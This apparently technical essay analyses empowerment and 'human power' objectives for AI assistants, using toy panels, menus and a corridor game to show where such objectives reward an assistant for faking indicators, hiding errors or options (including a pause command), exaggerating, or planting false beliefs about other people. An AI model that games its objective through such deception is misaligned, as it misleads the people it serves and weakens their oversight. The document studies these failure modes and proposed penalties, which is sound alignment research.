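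They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the reward while giving the person a strictly more informative signal. One signal is at least as informative as another if adding noise to the first, without knowing the state, could produce the second. Wiring the indicator lights to the buttons when the assistant could have wired them to the doors would qualify if the choice made no other difference.

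In many cases, the assistant has no reason to interfere. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and succeeds half the time. It can turn on logging, which shows the person whether the installation worked. Her payoff from running her experiment is 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed, and her payoff from giving up is 0. Without the log, running the experiment would average -0.5, so she gives up. With the log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Earlier work found that training on human ratings can instead reward hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

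Private information creates the first exception. The person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If eight versions are available and two are compatible, a random choice from the full list works a quarter of the time, while any choice from the shortened list works. She can take the list at face value and still benefit, without any secret code.

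The assistant does not need to interfere if it has a free and unlimited channel for telling her what it knows. In practice, messages take time to read and she may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to persist even for assistants that can send text. The need also disappears, in a different sense, if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference at this level.

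In the second exception, the assistant interferes to learn what the person wants. She is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is GPU-based or CPU-based, and slightly about the CPU's brand. If both machines are CPU-based, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. By making one of them look GPU-based, the assistant can learn from her choice which type she prefers and use that when it schedules her later jobs.

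This case is closer to the fake lights than to the shortened list, because she makes a real choice based on a false description. The incentive depends on her always picking whatever looks best in the moment. She could instead signal her stronger preference through her choice between two similar machines, but she and the assistant would have to agree on this odd convention in advance. Two-way communication removes the need for interference here, since she can state her preference. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be cumbersome, although one question about which type of machine she prefers might cover many decisions.

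The third exception arises from human error, even when neither side has private information. A person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives both values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. She chooses each setting with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected value and β measures how reliably she picks the better one.

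With β = 1, the summary leaves her comparing 4 with 0. She chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The summary's advantage is small, and at β = 0.1 the manual does better, at 2.60 compared with 2.39, because it makes her more careful when the stakes are high. Still, Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the optimal assistant interferes. They explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation does not include reading difficulty. It depends only on how far apart the two options appear to be.

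They also simulated a choice among five products to see how these incentives trade off. Each product's value is the sum of two random qualities. The person sees one quality, and the assistant may know the other and can hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the average reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant knew more. When it knew about two products and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which effectively made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products lowered the reward more, because it wasted information only she had.

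### Telling gaming from help

The fake lights are a clear case of informational gaming, because they raise the measured control without helping her open a door. The shortened list makes her more likely to get a working installation, but empowerment can wrongly rank the lights above it. If she can install only the versions she sees, shortening the list from eight to two lowers her capacity from 3 bits to 1, while the lights raise the capacity between her actions and her percepts from 0 bits to 1.

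These cases differ in what happens when the person learns the assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant interferes with her observations, though she may be less certain than she could have been. Knowing the policy makes the shortened list more useful to her and does not make the summary less useful. If she learns that the lights are wired to the buttons, she can learn nothing about the doors from them, although the capacity from her actions to the lights is still 1 bit. If she knows that the disguised machine's description may be false, the assistant can no longer assume that her choice reveals what she prefers.

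Hiding options does not always help a person, even when the assistant discloses it. An assistant could openly remove the versions that its developer would rather she did not use, and she would understand the list but have fewer good choices. A list shortened to compatible versions helps because the assistant knows that she wants one of those. An assistant that maximizes empowerment without considering her goals has much weaker grounds for deciding what to leave out.

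## Predicting what the person will do with what she knows

Channel capacity counts a keypad in full even if the person doesn't know its codes, because the free-choice assumption lets her press the keys in any pattern. Predicting what she will actually do makes the measure depend on her knowledge again. In this hybrid, her beliefs determine which button she presses, and the assistant's best estimate of the wiring determines which door opens. Misleading her about the panel should then lower the assistant's score, because she will press the wrong button, but whether it does depends on how the measure scores the door that opens.

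### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes the first step by dropping the free-choice maximum. Its objective, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's action and a later state of the world, given how she and the assistant actually behave:

Effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is her action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is a state drawn at random from the future, with nearer states more likely. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead s⁺ is on average, roughly ten steps if γ is 0.9. One practical reason for the change is that an assistant can observe what a person does, but not what she would do if she behaved in the most informative way possible.

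A hidden third button on the panel now adds nothing to the assistant's score until she uses it, so the assistant has a reason to show it to her. The assistant gains nothing by telling her that a dead panel works, because door 1 opens whatever she presses.

But mutual information measures only how much the door depends on the button, not whether she gets the door she wanted. Suppose she wants each door equally often and believes that a crossed panel is straight. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit, even though she gets the wrong door every time. Confusing her can even raise the score. If she knows the wiring and always wants door 1, she scores 0 bits. If the assistant then peels off the labels and she has to guess, her score rises to 1 bit, although she now gets door 1 only half the time.

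Myers and colleagues prove a theorem about when effective empowerment is a good stand-in for what a person wants:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

The average is over all the reward functions she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem holds for sufficiently long horizons if her possible rewards are spread evenly over the states of the world and every state remains reachable. It also assumes that she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's true value given what the assistant will actually do, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions.

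The two failures on the panel fall outside these conditions. A person who always wants door 1 violates the even spread, and a person who mistakes crossed wiring for straight has the wrong values for her actions. The theorem therefore does not cover an assistant that changes what she believes. It also gives only a lower bound on reward, so effective empowerment can rise without reward rising. The bound weakens as people become more reliable. A total of 1 bit guarantees an average reward of at least 0.23 if β is 10, but only 0.02 if β is 100.

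The proof also relies on a horizon so long that her current action no longer directly affects the future state. The action carries information about that state only because it reveals her goal, and this is quite different from control in the ordinary sense.

The method estimates this quantity by training neural networks to predict how likely a future state is, with and without the person's action as an input. The difference between the two predictions is the assistant's reward. In the AvE study's grid of movable blocks, the new method and AvE did about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

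A second test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program that imitates human play took the person's role. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring her reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
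| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant roughly matched or beat both older methods, so it is the fairer baseline, and the new assistant beat it by 21% to 40%. In one kitchen, the new assistant learned to wait until the simulated person had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. Following her lead made her choice of pot matter more.

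The assistant could not game the reward by manipulating information in these kitchens, because both players saw everything and the assistant could not send messages. However, Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations might exploit the reward.

### Predictable text

Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to language models with a simple bound. The information that a programmer's next token (a word or part of a word) carries about the rest of the program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token:

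I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

The method cuts an existing program at a random point and finds the longest continuation that a language model gives a probability above 2^(−η). The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop. In the main simulations η was 0.32, so the whole continuation needed a probability of at least 80%. In the user study η was 4, which lowered the threshold to about 6%. The model that estimated the probabilities was given only the code so far, not the problem statement, so it was uncertain wherever the code didn't show what the programmer intended.

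The bound is useful in only one direction, because unpredictable text may carry as little information about the program's future as boilerplate does. A variable name, for example, is hard to guess but usually makes no difference. The assistant will stop there anyway, so the programmer has to type a few more characters.

In the user study, the assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the baseline, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants still accepted only 8.1% of them, though they later deleted fewer of the accepted characters than with the baseline. They rated the assistant's suggestions as more relevant than the baseline's 61% of the time, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

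Ellis and colleagues observe that a programmer may accept a suggestion that looks good but introduces a bug. They therefore also scored simulated sessions by whether the finished program passed its tests, with a discount for the text the programmer had to read and write. The training did not reward acceptance. It used 4,138 competition problems with solutions that another language model had already written, so the assistant's actions could not change the text it learned from. This protects a user against an assistant that learns to influence her, but it also means the assistant gains nothing by teaching her.

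### From beliefs to power

Heitzig and Potham bring goals back into the measure by estimating how well the person would do at each goal she might have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version of their work, sets out the calculation in four steps:

1. For each goal and each action, the assistant estimates how likely the person thinks the action is to achieve the goal. These are her believed values.
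2. It predicts her choice from these values. With some probability she follows habit, and otherwise she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is now the believed value.
3. It computes her goal-attainment capability, C, which is the probability that this behaviour would achieve the goal. Here it uses its own best estimate of the environment and of what everyone, including itself, will do. Goals she reaches later count for less.
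4. It combines the capabilities into her power, measured in bits: I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum runs over all her possible goals.

The revised version of August 2026 takes the prediction of her behaviour as given and keeps the first two steps as an example of how to make that prediction.

For the panel, suppose the two possible goals are opening door 1 and opening door 2. Suppose also that the person is fully rational, that delay doesn't matter and that ζ is 2. If she knows that the wiring is straight, both capabilities are 1 and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the panel is dead, she can open only door 1, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the panel works but has no labels, she has to guess, so each capability is ½ and her power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. The table adds the other measures, with effective empowerment computed for a person who wants each door equally often.

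| Wiring | What she believes | Objective | Subjective | Effective | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossed | Straight | 1 | 1 | 1 | −∞ |
| Straight | Straight or crossed, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dead | Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | Straight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Power is the only measure that distinguishes the person who understands her panel from the person who has it backwards. The mistaken person's power is minus infinity because she never reaches either goal, and the logarithm of 0 has no finite value. The 2025 version's requirement that every course of events fulfil some possible goal is meant to avoid this. It isn't enough here, because the mistaken person always fulfils the goal she doesn't have. The revised version requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy some goal. Counting "leave things as they are" as a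 goal adds 1 to each sum, so the five rows become 1.58, 0, 0.58, 1 and 1 bits, in the same order as before.

Power gives the assistant a reason to report a fault when the person can do something about it. On the dead panel, her power is 0 bits whether or not she knows about the fault. But suppose knowing would let her call an electrician, and she would then reach door 2 with a capability of 0.8. A warning raises her power to log₂(1 + 0.64), or 0.71 bits, and reassurance leaves it at 0. Under subjective empowerment, the same warning lowered the score.

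The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires power to rise when capability moves from a goal that is harder to attain to one that is easier. Together with the other axioms, it forces ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. At that value, a person who can bring about any of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. She has 0 if the same outcome occurs whatever she does, and −log₂ k if chance picks one of the k outcomes.

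Under this choice, an assistant that could not label the buttons would do better to cut the wires. The unlabelled panel scores a full bit less than the dead one, even though a person at either panel gets the door she wants half the time, averaged over the two goals. The problem shrinks if she can try again. Suppose that each press applies a discount factor of 0.9 and that opening the wrong door does no harm. After a failed first press on the unlabelled panel, she knows which button to press next, so that panel gives her 0.55 bits of power, compared with −0.30 for the dead panel and 0.70 for the labelled one. The incentive to remove a confusing option therefore persists mainly where a person gets a single attempt, as with an emergency exit.

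### Labels and commitments

In the 2025 version's own example, the person presses a button to make a request to the robot. The person wants task A or task B, and the robot doesn't know which. It can do one of the tasks immediately, promise to treat button 1 as a request for A and button 2 as a request for B, promise the reverse, or wait for a press and then decide.

The paper assumes that she expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out, and it explicitly makes this assumption for its effect on the robot's incentives, not for realism. Without a promise, both buttons look useless to her, so she chooses at random. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons but she doesn't know the plan, her power is −1 bit. If the robot does task A without being asked, her power is 0 bits. With either promise, her power is 1 bit, so the robot labels its buttons.

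Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for a robot that can bind itself at the start to any fixed way of behaving. They assume a single, perfectly rational person who assigns some probability to everything the robot has not ruled out, and whose goals don't depend on whether it makes a commitment. A robot that fully maximizes their objective can then do no better than to commit to whatever it would have done anyway. The commitment doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but it tells her what that behaviour will be, so she can plan around it and do at least as well as before, whatever her goal.

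The proposition assumes that the person understands the commitment, but few people could absorb a complete description of a capable assistant's behaviour. The two papers sketch a compromise for an assistant with only k buttons to label. The assistant sorts her possible goals into k groups, one per button, finds the best behaviour for each group, moves each goal to the group whose behaviour now serves it best, and repeats. Similarly, a printer's "draft" and "photo" buttons each cover many different things a person might want.

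The commitments in the proposition are also binding, so it doesn't cover false labels, but the measure itself does. If she trusts a label that swaps the two doors, both capabilities fall to 0, and the assistant gets the lowest possible score. More generally, learning something true can't make a fully rational person acting alone worse at reaching a goal. The assistant therefore can't increase her present power by deceiving her, although it may still conceal the hidden exit if it adds up her power over many steps.

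### When she cannot see the wiring

The main equations in the 2025 paper assume that everyone can see the state of the world. A supplement extends them to people who see only part of it. Each person remembers everything she has observed and uses Bayes's rule to form beliefs from it. Her predicted behaviour depends on that memory. The assistant, which has its own memory, computes the person's power separately for each memory she might have, then averages the results in a way that penalizes leaving her uncertain about the state.

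The hybrid loses much of its advantage because the supplement computes how well she would do by averaging over the states that her own memory makes likely. This is harmless if her beliefs are well calibrated. But suppose the owner of a dead panel trusts an assistant that tells her it works. She is then certain that the wiring is straight, so the calculation credits her with both doors and again scores the lie higher than the truth, at 1 bit compared with 0 bits.

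Averaging over the states the assistant considers likely would bring the score for the lie back to 0. The supplement presents its equations as one of several possible extensions, so the fault is in this particular formula, not in the general idea. The mistake is easy to make, though, because both versions look like natural ways to write "how well she would do given what she knows".

### The gridworld test

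The 2025 version includes one experiment. A simulated person stands behind a locked door in a small grid and wants to reach a particular square. The robot doesn't know which square, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five independent runs, it learned by trial and error to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so that she could pass.

Stepping aside is the most informative part, because a robot that cared only about unlocking doors would have no reason to do it. But the experiment provides little evidence about how power and channel capacity differ. Opening the door also increases the number of cells she can reach, so a robot maximizing objective empowerment would have much the same reason to help. The experiment also did not test deception, since the robot could not send messages or hide anything, and with only one person in the grid, it could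 not mislead people about each other. The revised version reports no new experiments and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

### Trimming the menu

Unlike an assistant that maximizes channel capacity, Heitzig and Potham's assistant stops adding options when more of them would cause too many mistakes. Suppose that each of k options achieves a different goal with certainty. The person picks the right one with probability

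C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and her power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is six if β and ζ are both 2.

The best number of options depends heavily on values that someone has to choose or estimate. The best menu has about 13 options when ζ is 1.5 and three when ζ is 3. How often the assistant expects the person to choose wrongly matters just as much. If ζ is 2 and the assistant expects her to pick the wrong one of two options more than 29% of the time, offering one option scores higher than offering both, so the assistant in effect decides for her.

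The next table shows how trimming the menu affects a person with β = 2 who might want any of 20 things. The last column is her chance of getting what she wants, averaged over all 20 goals, including those not on the menu.

| Menu | Picks the right option if it is there | Power | Gets what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 88% | 0.63 bits | 9% |
| 6 options | 60% | 1.09 bits | 18% |
| 12 options | 40% | 0.95 bits | 24% |
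| All 20 in one list | 28% | 0.65 bits | 28% |
| All 20 in four groups of five | 36% | 1.35 bits | 36% |

Cutting the list from 20 options to six raises her power but lowers her chance of getting what she wants. In this model, shortening a plain list always lowers that chance, shown in the last column. The shorter list scores higher on power because ζ makes a good chance at six goals count for more than a modest chance at 20. That may be reasonable if mistakes have serious consequences or she needs to rely on the options she has, but it is a poor reason to withhold the other 14 from someone who wants one of them.

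The grouped menu keeps every option and scores higher than any plain list, provided that the extra step takes little time or effort. She first picks a group and then an option within it. The right group has a 65% chance of leading to what she wants, so she chooses it 55% of the time, and she then picks the right option 65% of the time. Helping her choose more reliably also works better than removing options. With a search box that raised β from 2 to 3, the best plain menu would grow to 19 options and score 2.4 bits.

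So the objective gives an assistant reason to hide options mainly when it can't organize them or make them easier to choose between. A short menu helps the person only if she knows that it leaves options out and can see the rest when she wants. Otherwise the assistant is concealing options from her, even if its model of her is accurate.

The formula also doesn't determine which six options to keep. Any six of the 20 give the same power, so the assistant could leave out the ones it would rather she didn't use, such as a command that pauses it. In the previous example of a shortened list, by contrast, the assistant removed software versions because it knew they wouldn't work.

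### Exaggerating to a person who makes mistakes

True information can't hurt a fully rational person acting alone, but it can be less useful than a lie to someone who chooses imperfectly. Suppose two routes lead to her goal, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. If β is 2 and she knows these figures, the difference is so small that she takes the better route only 55% of the time and reaches her goal with probability 0.555.

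If the assistant tells her that the better route always works and the other never does, and she believes it, she takes the better one 88% of the time. Her capability rises to 0.588, and her power for this goal rises by 0.17 bits. The assistant computes both figures from the true success rates, not the false ones it gave her. Scoring the result in the true environment penalizes lies that lead her away from her goal but rewards lies that lead her toward it.

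The gain is small, and it depends on taking the e^(βQ) rule literally. A real person who hears that two routes are nearly equal might look more closely, or might have another reason to prefer one. She would also lose trust in the assistant after the "certain" route failed a few times. But an assistant could constantly overstate, by small amounts, the case for whatever it already considers best. Her choices would improve while her understanding of the alternatives got worse, and power as defined here would reflect only the improvement.

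### Useful false beliefs about other people

When several people are involved, false beliefs can be useful even if everyone is fully rational. Heitzig and Potham concede that their assistant might lead people to false beliefs about one another's behaviour when correct beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's total power as Heitzig and Potham measure it.

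A belief about what another person will do can become true because people hold it. Suppose two people want to leave a courtyard. A heavy gate opens only if both push it, and each person also has a side door that opens half the time. Each should go to the gate if they expect the other to go there, and otherwise use their own side door. If the assistant tells each of them that the other is heading for the gate, and both believe it, both go and the gate opens. The claim is true by the time they act, even if the assistant had no grounds for it when it made it.

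The assistant scores such cases by combining individual powers, giving most weight to whoever has least. In the simplest version, total power is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), where I is each person's power and the sum is over people. With ζ = 2 and escape as each person's only goal, the total is −1 bit if they meet at the gate and −3 bits if they use the side doors.

Other useful beliefs stay false. In an example from the 2025 version, two people each choose to cooperate or defect, much like giving way or pushing ahead in a narrow corridor. Each has a 3 in 4 chance of reaching their goal if both give way, and a 1 in 6 chance if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1 in 3 chance.

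When both people have correct beliefs and neither randomizes, one pushes ahead and the other gives way, for a total of −3.32 bits. The robot can raise the total to −1.83 bits by making each person believe that the other will push ahead. Both then give way, because each expects a 1 in 3 chance from giving way and only a 1 in 6 chance from pushing ahead. Since both give way, each actually has a 3 in 4 chance. Both beliefs are false when the people act on them, and both people find this out when they meet. According to the paper, the higher total might justify the manipulation.

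The two cases differ when people learn what the assistant is doing. Someone who knows that it sends everyone to the gate still has good reason to go if she expects the other person to follow the message too. The danger is that only one of them believes it, since a person pushing alone never gets out. In the corridor, someone who knows that the assistant tells everyone the same story will expect the other person to give way, and will push ahead. If both reason like this, each has a 1 in 6 chance. The lie works only while people don't know about it, and it is harder to repeat with people who have met in the corridor before.

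An honest assistant could achieve almost as much in the corridor. Suppose it announces that it will give each person a private instruction. A quarter of the time it tells both to give way. Otherwise it picks one person at random to push ahead and tells the other to give way. A person told to give way knows there is a 60% chance that the other was told to push ahead, which makes giving way exactly as good as pushing. A person told to push ahead knows that the other will give way. Neither can gain by disobeying, and each succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 75% under the lie.

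Their objective may still favour the lie by more than these figures suggest. After the draw, one person is usually left with a 1 in 3 chance, and the formula gives that person most of the weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe about others and what the assistant predicts those others will do. This penalty would apply to the story in the corridor but not to the message about the gate.

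## Scoring the person's beliefs against the true environment

Usable control depends on how the panel works and whether the person is right about it. Heitzig and Potham's power measure connects the two through her behaviour, so it gives the assistant no reason to correct a mistake that leaves her chances unchanged. A developer could instead score her beliefs directly and count them only when they are accurate. Wilson and colleagues see the mismatch between believed and true probabilities as one obstacle to defining "true empowerment", and this score would remove that obstacle. It would keep the free-choice assumption, because it ignores which buttons she has reason to press.

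### Inferring the button from the door

The standard algorithm for channel capacity runs through every action and outcome, and it needs the true probability of each outcome given each action. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method for agents that see the world through images, where the list would be far too long and nobody knows the probabilities. They wrote mutual information in the opposite direction, as the number of bits by which seeing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action:

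I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

The last term requires the correct probability of each action given the outcome. Replacing these probabilities with an estimate, q(a|s′), gives a lower bound that Barber and Agakov had derived earlier:

I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|s′)]

The expectation E averages over the actions the agent takes and the outcomes that actually follow. The two sides are equal when q is the correct inference. Otherwise, the right side is smaller by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct inference and q, which measures, in bits, how much one probability distribution differs from another.

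In Mohamed and Rezende's system, q is a neural network that learns from experience which actions led from one state to another. Training it improves the estimate of the agent's control without changing the control itself. If q is instead the person's own inference at the panel, where she sees a door open and judges which button caused it, then raising the score by improving q means teaching her how the panel works. This use of the bound is a construction from known results, so the arguments for and against it below come from the formula and not from experiments.

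Suppose she presses each button half the time, which makes H(A) 1 bit, and she is 90% sure that the wiring is straight and 10% that it is crossed. If it is straight, she always gives 90% to the right button and scores 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.848 bits. If it is crossed, she always gives the right button 10% and scores 1 + log₂ 0.1 = −2.322 bits. If the panel is dead, door 1 opens every time and she gives 90% to button 1, which is correct for half of the presses, so she scores −0.737 bits. A person with no idea gives each button 50% and scores 0 in all three cases, which is better than being confidently wrong.

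The next table uses the earlier case where half of all panels are straight and half are dead. In it, the person keeps a 1% doubt about anything the assistant tells her. Without that doubt, a lie about a dead panel would score minus infinity.

| What the assistant does | Score if straight | Score if dead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.708 | −0.085 | 0.311 |
| Reports the wiring truthfully | 0.993 | 0 | 0.496 |
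| Reports good news and keeps quiet about faults | 0.993 | −0.085 | 0.454 |
| Always says that the buttons work | 0.993 | −2.336 | −0.672 |

The lie, which scored highest under subjective empowerment, now scores lowest. The assistant also has a reason to be honest about its uncertainty. If it thinks a panel is 80% likely to be straight and otherwise crossed, giving her that estimate scores an expected 0.28 bits. Claiming that the panel is straight and leaving her 99% sure scores an expected −0.34 bits. Checking the wiring before speaking would bring the score close to 1 bit, whereas under subjective empowerment the assistant had no reason to check.

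On the ten-switch keypad, a person who knows none of the codes gives each a probability of 1 in 1,024, and her score is 10 − 10 = 0 bits. She scores 5 bits if she knows only the floor settings and 10 if she knows the full list. An assistant therefore gains nothing by replacing a familiar panel with the keypad unless it also explains the codes.

Mohamed and Rezende call q a planning distribution because it leads from a result back to the action that produces it. The person needs the same inference when she wants door 2 and has to choose a button. But the score also depends on how sure she is, which may not affect what she does. With straight wiring, a decisive person presses the right button every time whether she is 60% or 90% sure, but she scores 0.26 bits in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The assistant can therefore raise the score by reassuring her about something she already gets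 right.

### Receivers that assume the wrong channel

Communication engineers face a similar problem when a receiver has a wrong estimate of the channel. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys how much information a sender can still transmit when the receiver decodes every signal as if its assumed channel were the real one and the sender can choose only the code. One of the simplest rates in this theory equals the score above, with the assumed channel in place of the person's beliefs. Scarlett and colleagues describe this rate as rather limited and note that it may be negative.

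The usual improvement raises all of the receiver's assumed probabilities to a power s, choosing the s that gives the highest rate. A positive s doesn't change the ranking of the possible messages, so the receiver makes the same choices. Setting s to 0 gives a rate of 0, so the improved rate is never negative.

For an assistant, though, this improvement would remove much of what makes the score useful. Suppose the panel's loose contact opens the wrong door one time in ten. After seeing a door open, a person who is 60% sure of the matching button scores 0.20 bits, one who is 90% sure scores 0.53 and one who is 99% sure scores 0.32. The original score is highest when the person has the right degree of confidence, whereas the improved rate is 0.53 bits for all three.

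On a dead panel, the improved rate is 0 bits whether the owner knows about the fault or is nearly certain that the buttons work, so the objective does not penalize the assistant for lying. For channels with two inputs and two outputs, a further refinement always gives either the full capacity or 0. It gives 0 when the receiver has the relation between input and output backwards, such as when a person believes a crossed panel is straight.

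Scarlett and colleagues also note that choosing the best code for a mistaken receiver may require knowing both the true channel and the assumed one. If nobody knows the true channel, they suggest that the rate of a code designed for the assumed channel may be more meaningful. Similarly, the person cannot adjust how often she presses each button to account for a mistake she is unaware of, so the developer should fix those frequencies in advance. Maximizing over them, as empowerment does, would again guarantee a score of at least 0, because someone who always presses button 1, and knows that she does, has nothing to infer and cannot be wrong.

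### Whose truth and whose beliefs

The assistant has to compare the person's beliefs with the true environment, but it has direct access to neither. It uses its own world model as the "true environment", so when that model is wrong, the score rewards agreement with the assistant. For example, if the assistant mistakes a crossed panel for a straight one, and the person is 90% sure that the panel is crossed, the assistant computes a score of −2.32 bits and has a reason to talk her out of a correct belief.

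The bound offers some protection because, as Mohamed and Rezende point out, an agent can estimate the expectation from recorded actions and outcomes without knowing the true probabilities. The agent would soon learn from a log of presses and door openings that the panel is crossed, but the log would contain little or nothing about an emergency exit that nobody has used.

Estimating the person's beliefs is harder. An assistant that assumes she reads every label will credit itself for labels she never looks at. It could ask her which button opens door 2, but if her answers determine its reward, it can increase that reward by coaching her on the questions. She might learn to recite a keypad's codes but be unable to recall them in an emergency.

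Errors in memory can also make silence score better than a useful explanation. Suppose a person who knows nothing about the wiring hears one explanation of it. She has a 30% chance of remembering it backwards, and she will be 95% sure of her memory either way. The explanation raises her chance of opening the door she wants from 50% to 70%, but the expected score falls from 0 to −0.35 bits. Saying nothing scores better whenever the chance of a mix-up is above 22%. The assistant could avoid the problem by printing a label or by warning her that people often confuse the buttons. If the warning left her 70% sure of what she remembered, the expected score would be 0.12 bits.

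### Unscored lies and the hidden exit

Some lies do not affect the person's inference from door to button. Suppose each button opens its own door half the time and otherwise does nothing, but the assistant tells her that the buttons work nine times in ten. She can still tell which button was pressed when a door opens, and she still can't tell when nothing happens. Because her inferences are all correct, she scores the full 0.5 bits possible with this panel, even though she badly overestimates her chance of getting out.

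A general result in Scarlett and colleagues explains why. Multiplying the assumed probability of an outcome by the same factor for every input never changes the receiver's decisions. The assistant can therefore exaggerate how well the buttons work, as long as it exaggerates by the same factor for each one.

Scoring her predictions instead of her inferences closes this gap. The formula becomes

H(S′) + E[log₂ p_b(s′|a)]

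where p_b(s′|a) is the probability she gives to the outcome before it happens. This is also a lower bound on mutual information, and it falls short by the divergence between the true and the believed action-outcome probabilities. The exaggeration about the buttons now lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.24 bits. Scarlett and colleagues mention the same divergence as the penalty one might expect a receiver to pay for assuming the wrong channel, and show that the real loss can be smaller. The prediction score is therefore too strict as a measure of communication, but it suits a person who wants to know what will happen when she presses a button.

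Neither version covers lies about things outside the outcome variable. If the outcome is only the option chosen, both scores would stay at 2 bits throughout the manipulation trial by Sabour and colleagues, as objective and subjective empowerment did. The prediction score would reflect the manipulation only if the outcome included the later consequences, and an assistant would then need to predict how each choice would turn out for her.

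The hidden exit also remains a problem when the assistant sums its score over time. Suppose the person in the hub thinks the third action almost certainly does nothing, with a 1% chance that it leads to the quiet room. If she found herself in that room, she would know that only the third action could have brought her there. Her inferences are perfect, so over ten steps the inference score gives the assistant 15.85 bits for concealing the exit, as objective empowerment did, and 1.585 bits for revealing it.

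The prediction score is more demanding, because she assigns only a 1% probability to the third action's true outcome. Concealment then scores −6.3 bits, and telling her scores higher. But if she gives the room a 10% chance and still doesn't try the action, concealment scores 4.8 bits and again beats telling her. An assistant could therefore keep her in the hub by being vague about the exit, without denying that it exists.

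### Penalties for false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham's suggested penalty for false beliefs about other people is also a divergence. They call it "Shannon divergence" and would subtract it from their measure of power. They hope it would discourage lies and encourage the assistant to share its own predictions. They present it as one possible addition and do not specify its weight.

The penalty in the formula of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* covers only each person's beliefs about the other people, which it compares with those people's predicted behaviour. Someone alone at a panel therefore incurs no penalty, whatever the assistant tells her about the wiring or about itself.

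The weight the penalty needs depends partly on what "Shannon divergence" means. In the narrow corridor described earlier, falsely telling each person that the other would push ahead raised total power by 1.49 bits over honest play. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each person's penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to the other's actual action. If each is certain that the other will push ahead, and both give way, the penalty is infinite, so any positive weight outweighs the gain from lying.

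But each person gives way if they think the other is at least 60% likely to push ahead, so the assistant can tell a milder lie and incur only a finite penalty. The table compares this penalty with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version that never exceeds 1 bit per person.

| Divergence | Penalty if both are certain | Penalty if both are 60% sure | Weight needed to make honesty score higher |
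|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | Infinite | 2.64 bits | 0.56 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2 bits | 0.79 bits | 1.88 |

The required weight rises with the stakes. Suppose a person who gives way to someone pushing ahead has a 1 in 100 chance of success instead of 1 in 3, and both have a 1 in 200 chance if both push. The gain from the lie is now 11.5 bits, because the formula counts the person with the least power so heavily. The assistant has to make each person 98% sure that the other will push, and the required weight rises to 1.01 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and to about 6.2 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Since the Jensen–Shannon penalty has an upper limit and the gain in bits does not, no single weight on that penalty is enough for every situation.

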